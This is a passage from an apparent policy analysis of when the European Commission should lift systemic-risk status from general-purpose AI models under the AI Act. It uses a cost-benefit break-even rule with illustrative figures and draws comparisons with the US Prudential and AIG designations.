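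The Commission could also limit the removal to two years, after which the status would return unless the provider showed that the conditions still held. This would put the burden of acting on the provider, which has better information than the Commission. If the provider broke a condition earlier, the duties should apply again at once, without the four months that the Digital Services Act allows. A provider that had done the safety work until recently would need little time to resume it.

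The Commission can explain in its Guidelines how it will use its discretion, including how long a decline must last. The legal basis for removals that expire automatically is less certain, because Article 52(5) does not mention them. A yearly review of every model, like the one in the US law, would require amending the AI Act. It would be the most valuable of these changes, because it would also cover models that have the status by presumption and cannot request reassessment.

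Finally, the Commission should publish its reasons. It will have to withhold some details, especially about how a model could help an attacker, but it could publish the tests, the thresholds and the main results. Providers could then predict how it would treat them, and outside researchers could spot a mistake before it caused harm.

### What would each mistake cost?

The Commission can make two mistakes. It can remove the status from a model that is still dangerous, or keep it on a model that is not. A simple rule compares them. The Commission should remove the status only if

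Δp × H < C,

where Δp is the yearly probability of serious harm that removal would *add*, H is the size of that harm in money, and C is the yearly cost of keeping the status.

Suppose keeping the status costs €5 million a year, and the harm it is meant to prevent would cost €10 billion. The break-even probability is 5 million divided by 10 billion, or 0.05% (1 in 2,000) a year. If removing the status would raise the annual probability of that harm by less than this, the duties cost more than they are worth. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. The table shows how the break-even point changes with other values.

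| Yearly cost of keeping the status | Harm of €1 billion | Harm of €10 billion | Harm of €100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| €5 million | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| €20 million | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

A pandemic could cost far more than €100 billion, so even a tiny added probability would justify keeping the status on a model that might help cause one. The rule also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain smaller loss, but many people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, which would lower the break-even point further.

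The added probability is the part of the model's risk that the duties would prevent, not its total risk. Suppose that, without the duties, a model would have a 0.2% chance each year of contributing to a €10 billion disaster, and that the duties would prevent a quarter of such disasters. Removal would then add 0.05 percentage points, which is exactly the break-even point in the example. The added probability would be lower if the provider would keep the same safeguards voluntarily, or if attackers could get equal help from a better open-weight model. A fairly safe model can therefore fail the test while a dangerous one passes, if the duties make a difference only for the first.

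#### Applying the rule to Prudential

Prudential estimated that its designation cost $135 million a year, according to Kress. Cordray put the US government's rescue of AIG at about $180 billion. By a rough calculation from these figures, Prudential's designation was worth its cost if it reduced the yearly chance of a disaster on that scale by more than about one in 1,300.

Both figures are imperfect. Prudential had an interest in a high estimate of its costs, and the damage to the economy can be greater or smaller than the size of a rescue. But the calculation shows that the argument over Prudential depended on whether supervision changed the annual risk by more than one in 1,300, as Prudential's critics had to believe, or by less, as its supporters had to.

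No test can directly measure a probability this small. The formula for repeated failures in the previous section implies that someone would have to observe about 6,000 models for a year without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.05%. The Commission would instead have to combine estimates of, for example, how many people might attempt an attack, how much the model would help them and how often the duties would stop them. Each estimate is uncertain, and the result could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The rule is still useful because both sides would have to state what they believe.

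#### Needless duties also do harm

It would be easy to conclude that the Commission should always keep the status when in doubt. But the cost of needless duties goes beyond the provider's own bill. A provider with €20 million in yearly revenue might withdraw its model from the EU rather than spend €5 million on compliance. If its customers would lose €15 million worth of useful service each year, the total cost of keeping the status is closer to €20 million than €5 million, and the break-even probability for a €10 billion harm rises from 0.05% to 0.2%. (If the provider leaves, it saves its €5 million but loses its EU sales, so the exact figure depends on its profits.)

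Keeping a designation for too long can also harm competition. Keith Noreika, the acting head of the US national bank regulator, supported AIG's release partly because he thought designating one company and not its rivals was unfair and arbitrary. He also feared it favoured companies with political connections. In AI, a small provider with one ageing model cannot spread the cost of a safety team over many models as large developers can. Duties that are no longer needed could therefore leave customers with fewer suppliers and more dependent on the largest ones.

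Supervising a harmless model can increase the risk from others by taking up officials' time. Suppose officials could instead examine a newer model and reduce its yearly chance of causing a €10 billion disaster by 0.02 percentage points, which would be worth €2 million a year. If the duties on the old model cost its provider €5 million, the full cost of keeping them would be €7 million, and the break-even probability would rise to 0.07%.

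#### How long would a mistake last?

The rule compares yearly figures, but the damage from a mistake also depends on how quickly the Commission corrects it. Suppose wrongly removing a model's status adds a 0.2% yearly chance of a €10 billion harm, which is an expected loss of €20 million a year. If the Commission restores the duties after three months, the expected loss is €5 million, but if it takes two years, the expected loss is €40 million. Regular monitoring and quick reinstatement therefore make it reasonable to approve some removals that would otherwise be too risky.

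This argument fails if the provider publishes the model's parameters after the status is removed, because restoring the status would not recall copies already downloaded. Any removal of the status from a closed model should therefore require the provider to notify the Commission before publishing the parameters, and to wait until the Commission has assessed the model on the assumption that anyone can download and modify it.
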